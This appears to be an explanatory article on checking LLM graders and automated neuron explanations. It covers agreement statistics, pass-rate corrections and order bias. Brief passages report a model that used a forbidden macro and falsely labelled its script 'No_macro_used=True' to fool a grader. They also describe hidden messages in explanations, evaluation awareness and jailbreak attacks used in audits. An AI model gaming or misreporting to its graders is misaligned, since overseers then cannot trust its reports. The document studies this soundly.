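# Checking whether language models can be trusted to grade answers and explain neurons

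## How language models came to grade answers and explain neurons

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have used language models for two jobs that people used to do. The first is grading, in which a language model reads an answer, usually another model's, and returns a score or a verdict. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that does it is a grader. The second is explanation, in which a language model describes in words what some internal part of a model responds to, and another model helps score the description. Both uses spread because there was far more material than people could read. In both cases, someone still has to check whether the scores can be trusted.

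### Marking answers that have no answer key

Older tests of language models ask for answers that a short script can check. In MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the model picks one of four letters, and the script compares that letter with the answer key. Chat assistants can't be tested this way because their users ask for travel posts, explanations and advice, and two good replies to such a request may share hardly a phrase. Formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called these formulas ineffective for open questions and thought it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that would do better.

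One of their examples starts with an exam question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds in the secondary market. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations, both answer correctly that the money supply increases. The user then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats the phrase about the money supply three times, making it longer each time, while Vicuna-13B writes about interest rates, inflation and employment. An answer key gives both models full marks on the exam question but can't be used to grade the follow-up.

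People can easily judge the follow-up, but Zheng and colleagues described human evaluation as "exceptionally slow and costly". They proposed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute, partly because developers had already trained such models on people's ratings of answers. To test the idea, they built MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply. GPT-4's verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

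The grader receives a prompt with the question, the answer and instructions, often including a rubric (the written criteria for the mark), and returns a mark, usually with reasons. It can score one answer alone, or it can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, because *n* models make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring answers singly avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences and to give unstable results when the grader model changes.

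Either variant can also include a reference solution, which greatly reduced grading errors in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the answers of LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to reason step by step before the verdict cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. Twenty trials is a small sample, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Oddly, GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misgraded problems when it received the question alone, but went wrong when it also saw the other models' answers.

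Benchmarks with graders multiplied after that. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a critical study of such benchmarks, lists Arena-Hard-Auto and Alpaca Eval beside MT-bench. It also notes that an ordinary benchmark has to specify only a metric, whereas a benchmark with a grader must also specify the criteria for judging answers. The people who write those criteria therefore partly determine the results.

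### Describing units too numerous to inspect

The other job is explaining the neurons inside a model. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer turns lists of numbers into new lists of numbers. A neuron is a single unit in one of these layers. It outputs one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers say that the neuron "fires" where that number is high. ("Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces at a token.) To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers used to read the passages on which it fired most strongly and look for what they had in common. They might find, for instance, that it fired on full stops.

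In 2023 OpenAI argued that this kind of inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even GPT-2 XL, a small network with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400). At ten minutes per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 25 years to inspect them all.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, covered all 307,200 with GPT-4. The model whose insides are under study is the subject model, here GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps for each neuron:

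1. The researchers run the subject model on 50,000 texts, record the neuron's activations, and keep the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly.
2. An explainer, GPT-4, receives such texts together with the activations and writes a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. A simulator, also GPT-4, receives the description and a text, without the true activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
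4. A program compares the predictions with the true activations. The closer the match, usually in the sense of a correlation, the higher the explanation score.

Suppose the description is "ends of sentences" and the text is "It rained. We left." The simulator should predict high numbers at the two full stops and low numbers elsewhere. If the neuron fires only on full stops in legal documents, the high predictions will be wrong and the score will fall.

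OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It found over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, a fraction of one per cent of the total. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's. The technique also worked worse on larger subject models, even though its purpose was to make large models readable.

Part of the trouble may lie with the neuron as a unit. Many neurons fire on several unrelated things, and no short description fits them. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, and a common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

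h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation (the whole list of numbers), each d is a learned direction, and nearly all the weights a are zero for any given h. Each direction is a feature, and the hope is that it stands for one thing. But the sparse autoencoder doesn't name the directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a person or a model still has to study the passages on which a feature fires most and work out what it means, so features need explaining just as neurons did.

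The natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method from the AI company Anthropic, works without a list of features. It consists of two models: a verbalizer that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information.

### The weakness that both procedures share

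When language models grade answers or explain neurons, one model writes a text, another reads it, and the result is a score. The score alone doesn't show what produced it. For example, a history essay that gets nine out of ten may be good. It may also contain a wrong date that was in the grader's training data too, so the grader shares the error and doesn't lower the mark. Or the grader may have been influenced by the essay's length, its confident tone or a remark that the facts have been checked. GPT-4's failures with maths answers look like this kind of influence, since the same model did better when it couldn't see the answers.

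An explanation of a neuron can be checked against the neuron's true activations, which anyone with access to the subject model can record. A plainly false explanation will usually lead to poor predictions of those activations. For an essay there is often no such measurement, and the best available check is what people think of it.

But the activations only test whether the simulator predicted well, not whether it interpreted the description as a person would. If the explainer and the simulator are copies of the same model, they may interpret a vague phrase in the same peculiar way, and the score will be high even though a person would interpret the phrase differently. In the extreme case, the description contains a hidden message that another model can recover and a person cannot. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues took this possibility seriously enough to ask people which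 explanations they preferred, and that people did favour the ones with higher scores. This is reassuring about ordinary explanations from GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about a model trained to score well.

### Where graders work in 2026

Graders now produce many of the figures that developers publish about their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, includes results on HealthBench, a benchmark in which a grader marks replies in medical conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. Anthropic also relied on an "automated behavioral audit" before release, and concluded from it that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour and better than Mythos 5. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, drawn from about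 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, makes up tool results and can rewind the conversation. A separate grader then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, which comes to about 69,000 scores per model if every session is scored on every dimension.

A single figure can also depend on both grading and reading a model's internals. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript of Claude Mythos 5.2. A grader then scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the wording leaves the real prevalence unclear. The 43% also calls for caution because errors in reading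 the internals and errors in grading would both affect it.

In training, a model's output can serve as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the NLA's verbalizer with the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the activation that the reconstructor rebuilds from the verbalizer's text, so the reward is higher when ĥ is closer to the original activation h. Their paper also describes a case of what may happen to a model trained with rewards. In a training task that forbade macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA explanations of its activations described the line as a trick to mislead a presumed grader, which the model's visible output never mentioned. The macro and the false label are certain, but the evidence for the motive is weaker because NLA explanations contain false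 statements about the text at a substantial rate.

### Three questions to ask of a grade or a score

Disputes about graders are hard to follow partly because "reliable" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence of reliability in one sense as evidence of reliability in another.

The easiest thing to check is whether a measure gives the same result twice. Researchers run the grader again on the same answer, or swap the order of two answers, and count how often the verdict stays the same. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose from 65.0% to 77.5%. They warned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy. A grader that gives every answer seven out of ten, for example, is perfectly consistent but useless. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines the same distinction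 in small models that run on a user's own computer, and notes that earlier successes with large graders do not establish that small ones judge as well.

A grader's validity depends on what it is meant to measure. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared rankings of eight leading models and found that graders' preferences follow people's closely, though not perfectly, but correlate only weakly with benchmarks that have fixed answers. Such a grader may be a fair guide to what people will like but a poor guide to what is correct. Explanations of neurons can also be inaccurate, even when a model rates them highly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took the top 0.6% of neurons, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained, and treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so about a third of the predicted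 firings did not occur, and the explanations missed half of the firings that did.

A narrow claim is easier to support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a grader to decide whether an NLA explanation refers to a test situation. Two of them marked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This is good evidence that the grader is reliable on this task, but it does not show that the explanations are true.

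A grader can agree with people on ordinary answers and still fail on answers selected or trained for high marks, because training favours whatever raises the score, including the grader's mistakes. Nothing in the NLA's reconstruction objective requires readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbalizer on summaries and then penalise drift during later training. The explanations became more informative on tests with known answers, although some gains were small (on one classification test, from 83% to 86%). Reconstruction also improved during this training, but the writing steadily got worse and the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. The reconstruction score alone would not have revealed either problem. A grader or score that passed a check before such training therefore needs to be checked again afterwards, on the texts that the training produced.

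## Checking a grader against human judgement and correcting its scores

The usual way to check a grader is to have people judge some of the same answers and compare the verdicts. The comparison gives the grader's error rates, which evaluators can use to correct its pass rate on thousands of answers that nobody will read. The accuracy of this correction depends on which answers people judged and how well they judged them.

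### Drawing and labelling a sample

The evaluator should draw answers at random from those the grader will mark, with the same models, kinds of question and grading prompt. The sample size needed depends on how common the rarer verdict is. If one answer in ten is bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 bad ones, and a grader that catches 60% of bad answers may appear to catch anything from 40% to 80%. With 1,000 answers, about 100 of them bad, the margin of error shrinks to roughly 10 points either way.

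If an evaluator looks for bad answers only among those the grader failed, the grader will seem to catch nearly all of them, because the sample leaves out the bad answers it passed. The evaluator also has to label some of the passed answers, then weight the two groups to match their true proportions.

At least two people should label each answer separately, using the grader's own rubric and without seeing its verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of graders that decide whether a model's reply is harmful, gives an idea of the work involved. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers through Labelbox for another 4,272. Each hired labeller first had to pass a ten-example quiz. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed on whether the reply was harmful in 95% of them.

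The labels ran from 1 (the model refuses and explains why) to 5 (it complies fully), and any label of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The scale measured whether the model went along with the request, so a reply could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. Someone concerned with actual damage would classify some replies differently.

Before assessing the grader, the evaluator should measure how often the labellers agree with each other. Low agreement often means that the rubric is vague, in which case it needs rewriting and the answers need new labels. The agreement rate also provides a baseline for interpreting the grader's results. Suppose two experts each misjudge 10% of answers, independently. They will agree on 82% (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). A flawless grader would agree with either of them on 90%, and a grader as error-prone as they are would agree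 on 82%. So when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people about as often as people matched one another, this suggests that GPT-4 erred about as often as one of their raters. That inference fails if the grader and the raters tend to make the same mistakes, since shared mistakes also count as agreement.

### Tuning on one part and testing on another

Next, the evaluator splits the labelled answers into a tuning part and a test part. On the tuning part, they run the grader, read the cases where it disagrees with people, revise the rubric and try again. Once they are satisfied, they freeze the rubric and run the grader once on the test part. Only the test result is good evidence, because every round of tuning also fits the rubric to the peculiarities of the tuning answers.

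In Anthropic's NLA paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden motive. Claude Opus 4.6 then graded whether the agent's final report had identified the root cause. Two of the authors graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader's verdicts matched theirs, then froze it and applied it to all the runs. Freezing the rubric prevented further changes once the results were in. But the paper describes no separate test set, and agreement on the 22 reports used to adjust the rubric is weak evidence that the grader would match human verdicts on new ones. Even if it matched them on 22 out of 22 new reports, its error rate could still be nearly 13%.

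The researchers adjusted another team's rubric because they thought it gave too little credit to reports that established the root cause from the model's internals instead of its training data. They added a clause to credit such evidence. The clause may well be fair, but it favours the agents that had an NLA. A second batch of reports, graded by people who didn't know which tools each agent had used, would have done much to settle whether the clause was fair.

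### Agreement, kappa and the two kinds of error

Suppose that people and a grader have both judged the same 1,000 answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| People fail | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

The grader and people agree on 855 + 60 = 915 answers, or 91.5%. That is only slightly better than the 90% agreement a grader would get by passing every answer without reading it.

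Kappa takes account of this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the grader's verdicts had nothing to do with people's, both would still pass an answer in 0.900 × 0.895 = 80.55% of cases and both would fail it in 0.100 × 0.105 = 1.05%, which makes 81.6% in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.915 − 0.816) / (1 − 0.816) ≈ 0.54

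For the grader that passes everything, chance agreement is 90% and actual agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can be used to identify a useless grader, but it doesn't show what kind of mistakes a better one makes. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the grader passes, here 855 / 900 = 95%. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 60 / 100 = 60%. This grader passes 40% of bad answers, which is hard to guess from an agreement of 91.5%. Kappa also changes with the mix of answers. If 98% of the answers were good, the same grader with the same error rates would have a kappa of only 0.27.

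Kappa tends to fall when the rubric asks for finer distinctions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) compared grades from the open model Qwen 2.5 72B with expert labels on SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to science questions. The model received the question, a reference answer and the rubric. When it only had to choose between correct and incorrect, its accuracy was 76% and kappa was 0.51. With five categories, accuracy fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. The model was generally more lenient than the experts. It often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct, and its most common mistake was to confuse partially correct answers with correct ones. A teacher could perhaps use it to find plainly wrong answers, but should hesitate to let it award partial credit.

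Deng and colleagues also ran the grader ten times on each answer and handed the answer to a person when too few of the runs agreed. With two categories, raising the required majority from 55% to 95% increased accuracy on the remaining answers from 77.4% to 81.1%, while the share the grader handled itself fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. These figures imply that the grader had been right on only about 52% of the answers the stricter rule removed, so the rule did pick out the guesses. But nearly one in five of the remaining verdicts was still wrong.

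Even very high agreement with human judgement may not show that a grader is accurate enough for the way researchers use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 97% agreement for their other grader, which checks explanations for references to a test situation. The sample was 186 explanations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. The researchers ran the grader on explanations from 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the whole transcript if any of them was marked as containing a reference. An agreement of 97% doesn't rule out a false positive on one explanation in a hundred. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 39% of transcripts with nothing to find would still be flagged.

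In a more informative control, the whole procedure flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so false alarms are rare, at least in programming work. The paper has a weaker basis for its figures on false statements in NLA explanations. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the explanations' statements into true and false, and the paper describes it as generally reliable but sometimes mistaken, without giving an error rate in the main text.

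### When experts disagree or the labels are wrong

Reference labels contain mistakes too, and these count against the grader. When bad answers are rare, a few wrong labels are enough to make an excellent grader look mediocre. If 900 of 1,000 answers are truly good and labellers misjudge 5% of each kind, they will mark 45 good answers as bad and 5 bad answers as good, so 140 answers will be labelled bad. A grader that never errs would correctly pass 45 of those 140, so its specificity would appear to be 68% and its kappa would be 0.76.

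To correct mistaken labels, the evaluator should send another expert every case where the grader and the label disagree, plus a random share of the cases where they agree. The expert should see both verdicts without knowing which came from the grader. Reviewing only the disagreements is biased, because it can overturn labels only in the grader's favour and misses cases where the grader and the labeller made the same mistake. The evaluator should report the results both before and after the corrections.

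Sometimes experts still disagree after discussing a case, and there may be no single right label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose correction formula comes up below, assume in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles the matter. One such rule is to take the majority of a fixed panel, so that "pass" means "at least two of these three experts would pass it". Another is to record 0.67 when two of three experts pass an answer, which works for averages but not for sensitivity and specificity. Dropping the disputed answers without saying so is the worst choice, because it leaves only the easy ones and makes every grader look better than it is. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, readers need to know how many answers it affected.

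### Safety graders on unfamiliar outputs

Researchers had already found that the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed closely with people on fixed test sets. The paper audited them on the responses they grade in practice, which a model writes when someone is trying to break its safety training.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and put them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods of attack. Some simply repeat the request or have another model rephrase it, and others append strings of odd tokens. One, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered spellings. A fine-tuned grader called StrongREJECT then scored the replies, and people labelled only those that it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The percentages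 printed next to these counts are the wrong way round, but the paper also notes that labels become rarer from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.)

Four other graders then judged a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper reports their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Results depended on the combination of attack and model. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the score at which a grader calls something harmful didn't help. On a measure that covers every possible threshold, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack.

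The four graders would have done much better on all outputs together than these figures suggest, because most attacks fail and nearly any grader can recognise a flat refusal. The study left those easy cases out, and the only harmless replies it kept were ones that one grader had already wrongly flagged as harmful. Flagged replies still matter when researchers report an attack's success rate, because an attack usually counts as successful if the grader flags any of its attempts. If an attack makes 10,000 attempts and every reply is harmless, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will almost certainly still count the attack as a success. When the researchers multiplied the success rates by the grader's precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful), Best-of-N fell in one comparison from the most successful attack to the least. This adjustment is incomplete,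 because nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had let through, and some of those may have been harmful.

Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because they made the same mistakes. On some requests they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When all the other graders had misjudged a reply, the remaining grader's accuracy dropped to as low as 17%. If their mistakes had been independent, its accuracy would not have changed. The researchers also offer a more reliable benchmark of the 41 requests on which the graders did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. But they chose those requests by the graders' accuracy on these same labels, so accuracy would probably be lower on new labels.

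### Correcting a pass rate

If the grader's error rates are known, an evaluator can work back from the pass rate it reports to the true one. The grader's passes consist of good answers that it rightly passed and bad answers that it wrongly passed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

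Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for graders.

Suppose the grader from the table, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, passes 80% of a new model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or 72.7%. The raw score was too high because this grader passes 40% of bad answers and fails only 5% of good ones. In the table, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out (40 wrongly passed, 45 wrongly failed), so the raw rate of 89.5% was close to the true 90%. This grader's raw score is exactly right only when the true rate is 88.9%, and it is too high below that and too low above it.

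The corrected figure has two sources of uncertainty, the answers that the grader marked and the labels from which the evaluator estimated its error rates. With *p* for the observed rate, θ for the corrected rate, *n* for the number of graded answers, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of labelled good and bad answers, the variance is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

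With 10,000 graded answers and the labels in the table, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 72.7% plus or minus 5.3 points. Intervals constructed this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. About four fifths of the variance comes from the 100 bad answers, because the specificity is estimated from them alone, so labelling more good answers would hardly help.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose labelling a few answers of each kind, roughly estimating the error rates, and then choosing how many more of each to label. In this example, their rule would keep the total at 1,000 but use about 414 bad answers and 586 good ones, which would shrink the margin from 5.3 to 3.6 points. This requires a supply of known bad answers, and the grader's error rate on them must match its error rate on new bad answers.

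In simulations with 1,000 graded and 200 labelled answers, intervals computed from the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. The researchers also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and a tenth of the votes as labels. The correction brought the average error in the win rates of six models close to zero. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were between 18 and 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

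### Borrowing error rates from another model

Measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for every model saves labelling, but it can put models in the wrong order if the error rates differ between them. Suppose a second model's observed pass rate is 85%. With the same error rates, the formula gives 0.45 / 0.55 = 81.8%, above the first model's 72.7%. But if the second model writes its bad answers more persuasively and the grader catches only 40% of them, the corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.35 = 71.4%, which is below the first model's.

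Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error that borrowed rates cause:

error = [ θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity) ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Each difference is the grader's true rate on this model minus the borrowed rate, and the denominator uses the borrowed rates. Here the sensitivity is the same and the specificity differs by −0.20, so the error is 0.286 × 0.20 / 0.55, or 10.4 points, the gap between 71.4% and 81.8%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The closer it is to 0, the more it magnifies any mismatch between the true and borrowed rates.

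This kind of reversal occurs in real data. Fiedler had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reason through questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw the reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the correct answer. According to the benchmark's answer key, Gemma 3 was ahead by 4.8 points in biology. The raw grades put it behind by 12.7 points with one grader and 11.5 with the other. Correcting the grades with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers made the error larger, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both confidence intervals excluded a tie.

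The cause was that the graders' error rates differed between the two models. The larger gap was in sensitivity, with Mistral Large accepting 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Fiedler stresses the graders' low specificity on Gemma 3, but specificity was poor for both models. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference for Mistral Large was −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. This result is no longer misleading, but the interval is too wide for it to be useful.

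Testing whether J differs between the models, and borrowing rates only if the difference isn't statistically significant, isn't enough to guard against this. On the mathematics questions, the two models were practically level (Gemma 3 led by 0.3 points), and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Yet the correction with borrowed rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded a tie. When two models are close, even a small difference in how the grader treats them can decide the ranking. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low.

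### Combining a few human labels with many grades

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. It doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. People label a random sample of the model's answers, the grader marks both that sample and all the rest, and the evaluator uses the difference between the two sets of grades to adjust the human result:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the rest − grader's pass rate on the sample)

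Suppose people pass 75% of 200 labelled answers, while the grader passes 82% of the same 200 and 80% of the rest. Judging by the grader's pass rates, the sample seems to have been slightly easier than the rest, by 2 points. A number λ sets how much weight the grades get. The original version of the method uses λ = 1, so the estimate is 75 − 2 = 73%. The grader's leniency doesn't matter, because it affects both of its pass rates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A tuned version chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to people's, λ goes to 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

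Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the untuned version is more precise than the correction from sensitivity and specificity. For pass/fail grades, they also showed that the tuned version is as precise as any method can be with the same data. The figures below use their formulas to work out what the grader from the table would contribute. They assume a true pass rate of 72.7%, labels drawn at random from the model's own answers, and so many grades that only the labels limit the precision.

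| Method | 95% margin with 1,000 labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 human labels used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.8 points | 1,000 |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±3.6 points | about 1,670 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.3 points | about 710 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±2.2 points | 625 |

A grader that agrees with people on about 85% of this model's answers saves at most three in eight human labels. Correcting the grader's scores gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for their own method on Chatbot Arena with all seven graders they tried, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the point where the correction would improve on human labels. GPT-4.1-mini passed that point on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. By their formula, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity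 must reach about 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels at any pass rate.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the correction, because prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that resemble the ones in question. Reusing the table's labels for the new model would give the wrong result. The grader's pass rate on those 1,000 answers was half a percentage point below people's, so with λ = 1 the method would raise the new model's 80% to 80.5%, but the true figure is 72.7%. The correction gets this case right because it only requires the grader's error rates to stay the same when the share of good answers changes. They didn't stay the same for Fiedler's biology questions, and an evaluator can only check by labelling some of the new model's answers, which would also provide the labels that prediction-powered inference needs.

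On Fiedler's data the tuned version did best overall. In mathematics its estimates were within about a point of the true difference, and every interval contained it. In biology it ranked the two models correctly but estimated Gemma 3's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of the intervals were entirely above the true value. With such poor graders the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma 3 had probably done unusually well on those.

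The number of labels saved varies just as much. In the tuned version, the proportion saved equals the square of the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's. It is about 39% with the error rates that Fiedler measured for Gemma 4 31B grading Gemma 3's mathematics answers. For Mistral Large grading Gemma 3's biology answers, it is under 1%, so an evaluator could just as well use the human labels alone.

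## Testing whether grades change with things that should not matter

Comparing a model's grades with human labels shows how often the model is wrong but rarely shows why. A paired test checks for one particular cause. The evaluator changes an answer in a way that does not affect its quality, has the model grade both versions, and compares the grades. The test needs no human labels because the two grades should match, whatever the correct grade is.

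### How a paired test works

Suppose an evaluator adds a polite but empty closing paragraph to 100 answers, and the grader changes its verdict on 15 of them, 12 from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. The flip rate is 15%, and the pass rate rises by 9 percentage points. If the added paragraph had no effect and each changed verdict was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If the split had been 8 to 7, the pass rate would have moved by only 1 point, even though 15 verdicts changed.

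Some verdicts change even when the answer doesn't, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The evaluator should therefore grade the original answers twice. If 5% of verdicts change between the two gradings, the padding accounts for only about 10 of the 15 points.

Deng and colleagues also gave their grader altered versions of the students' science answers. Paraphrases made almost no difference to its accuracy, typos and filler words lowered it somewhat, and automatic synonym substitution lowered it most. But when the researchers looked at two answers that the grader had wrongly failed, they found that a synonym could change the meaning or break the grammar. A lower mark may then be fair, so a person should read a sample of the altered answers before attributing lower marks to grader error.

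### Order of presentation

When a grader compares two answers, the test is to swap their order and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose model A wins 40 of 100 pairs in both orders, model B wins 30 in both, and the other 30 go to whichever answer comes first. A's win rate is 70% if the evaluator always shows A first and 40% if A always comes second, so the order alone decides which model looks better. The average over both orders is 55%. Counting the 30 unstable pairs as ties, worth half a win each, also gives 55%, and readers can then see that the grader's verdict depended on the order in 30% of the pairs.

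Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders in *Reliability without Validity* and measured flip rates for 16 of them. The median rate was 9% on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder collection where one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% on MT-bench to 25% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Rates were higher on other tasks. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where graders compared replies that contained advertising, eight graders averaged 31.4%, and the lowest rate was 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25% to 76% for three small models.

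The direction of the effect also varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of summaries, and found 329 pairs where order affected the model's verdict. In 273 of them, it chose whichever summary came second, in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in 794 of 908 such pairs, though Norman and colleagues found only a slight lean on MT-bench. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a grader's order bias on one task will be the same on another.

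Grading every pair in both orders doubles the number of grading runs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does this and records a win only when the two verdicts agree. Choosing the order at random for each pair requires no extra runs and removes the average advantage from position, but doesn't reveal which verdicts are unstable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second run by using the grader's activations during the first to predict whether a swap would change the verdict. This requires access to the grader's internals, and training the predictor requires pairs graded in both orders.

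### Length and style

Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between graders' verdicts and the difference in length between two answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 graders, and they concluded that length has become a minor problem in ordinary pairwise grading. They warned that they had used only one rubric. The answers also differed in content, so this wasn't a paired test. If some long answers are thorough and others ramble, a bias towards length could go unnoticed.

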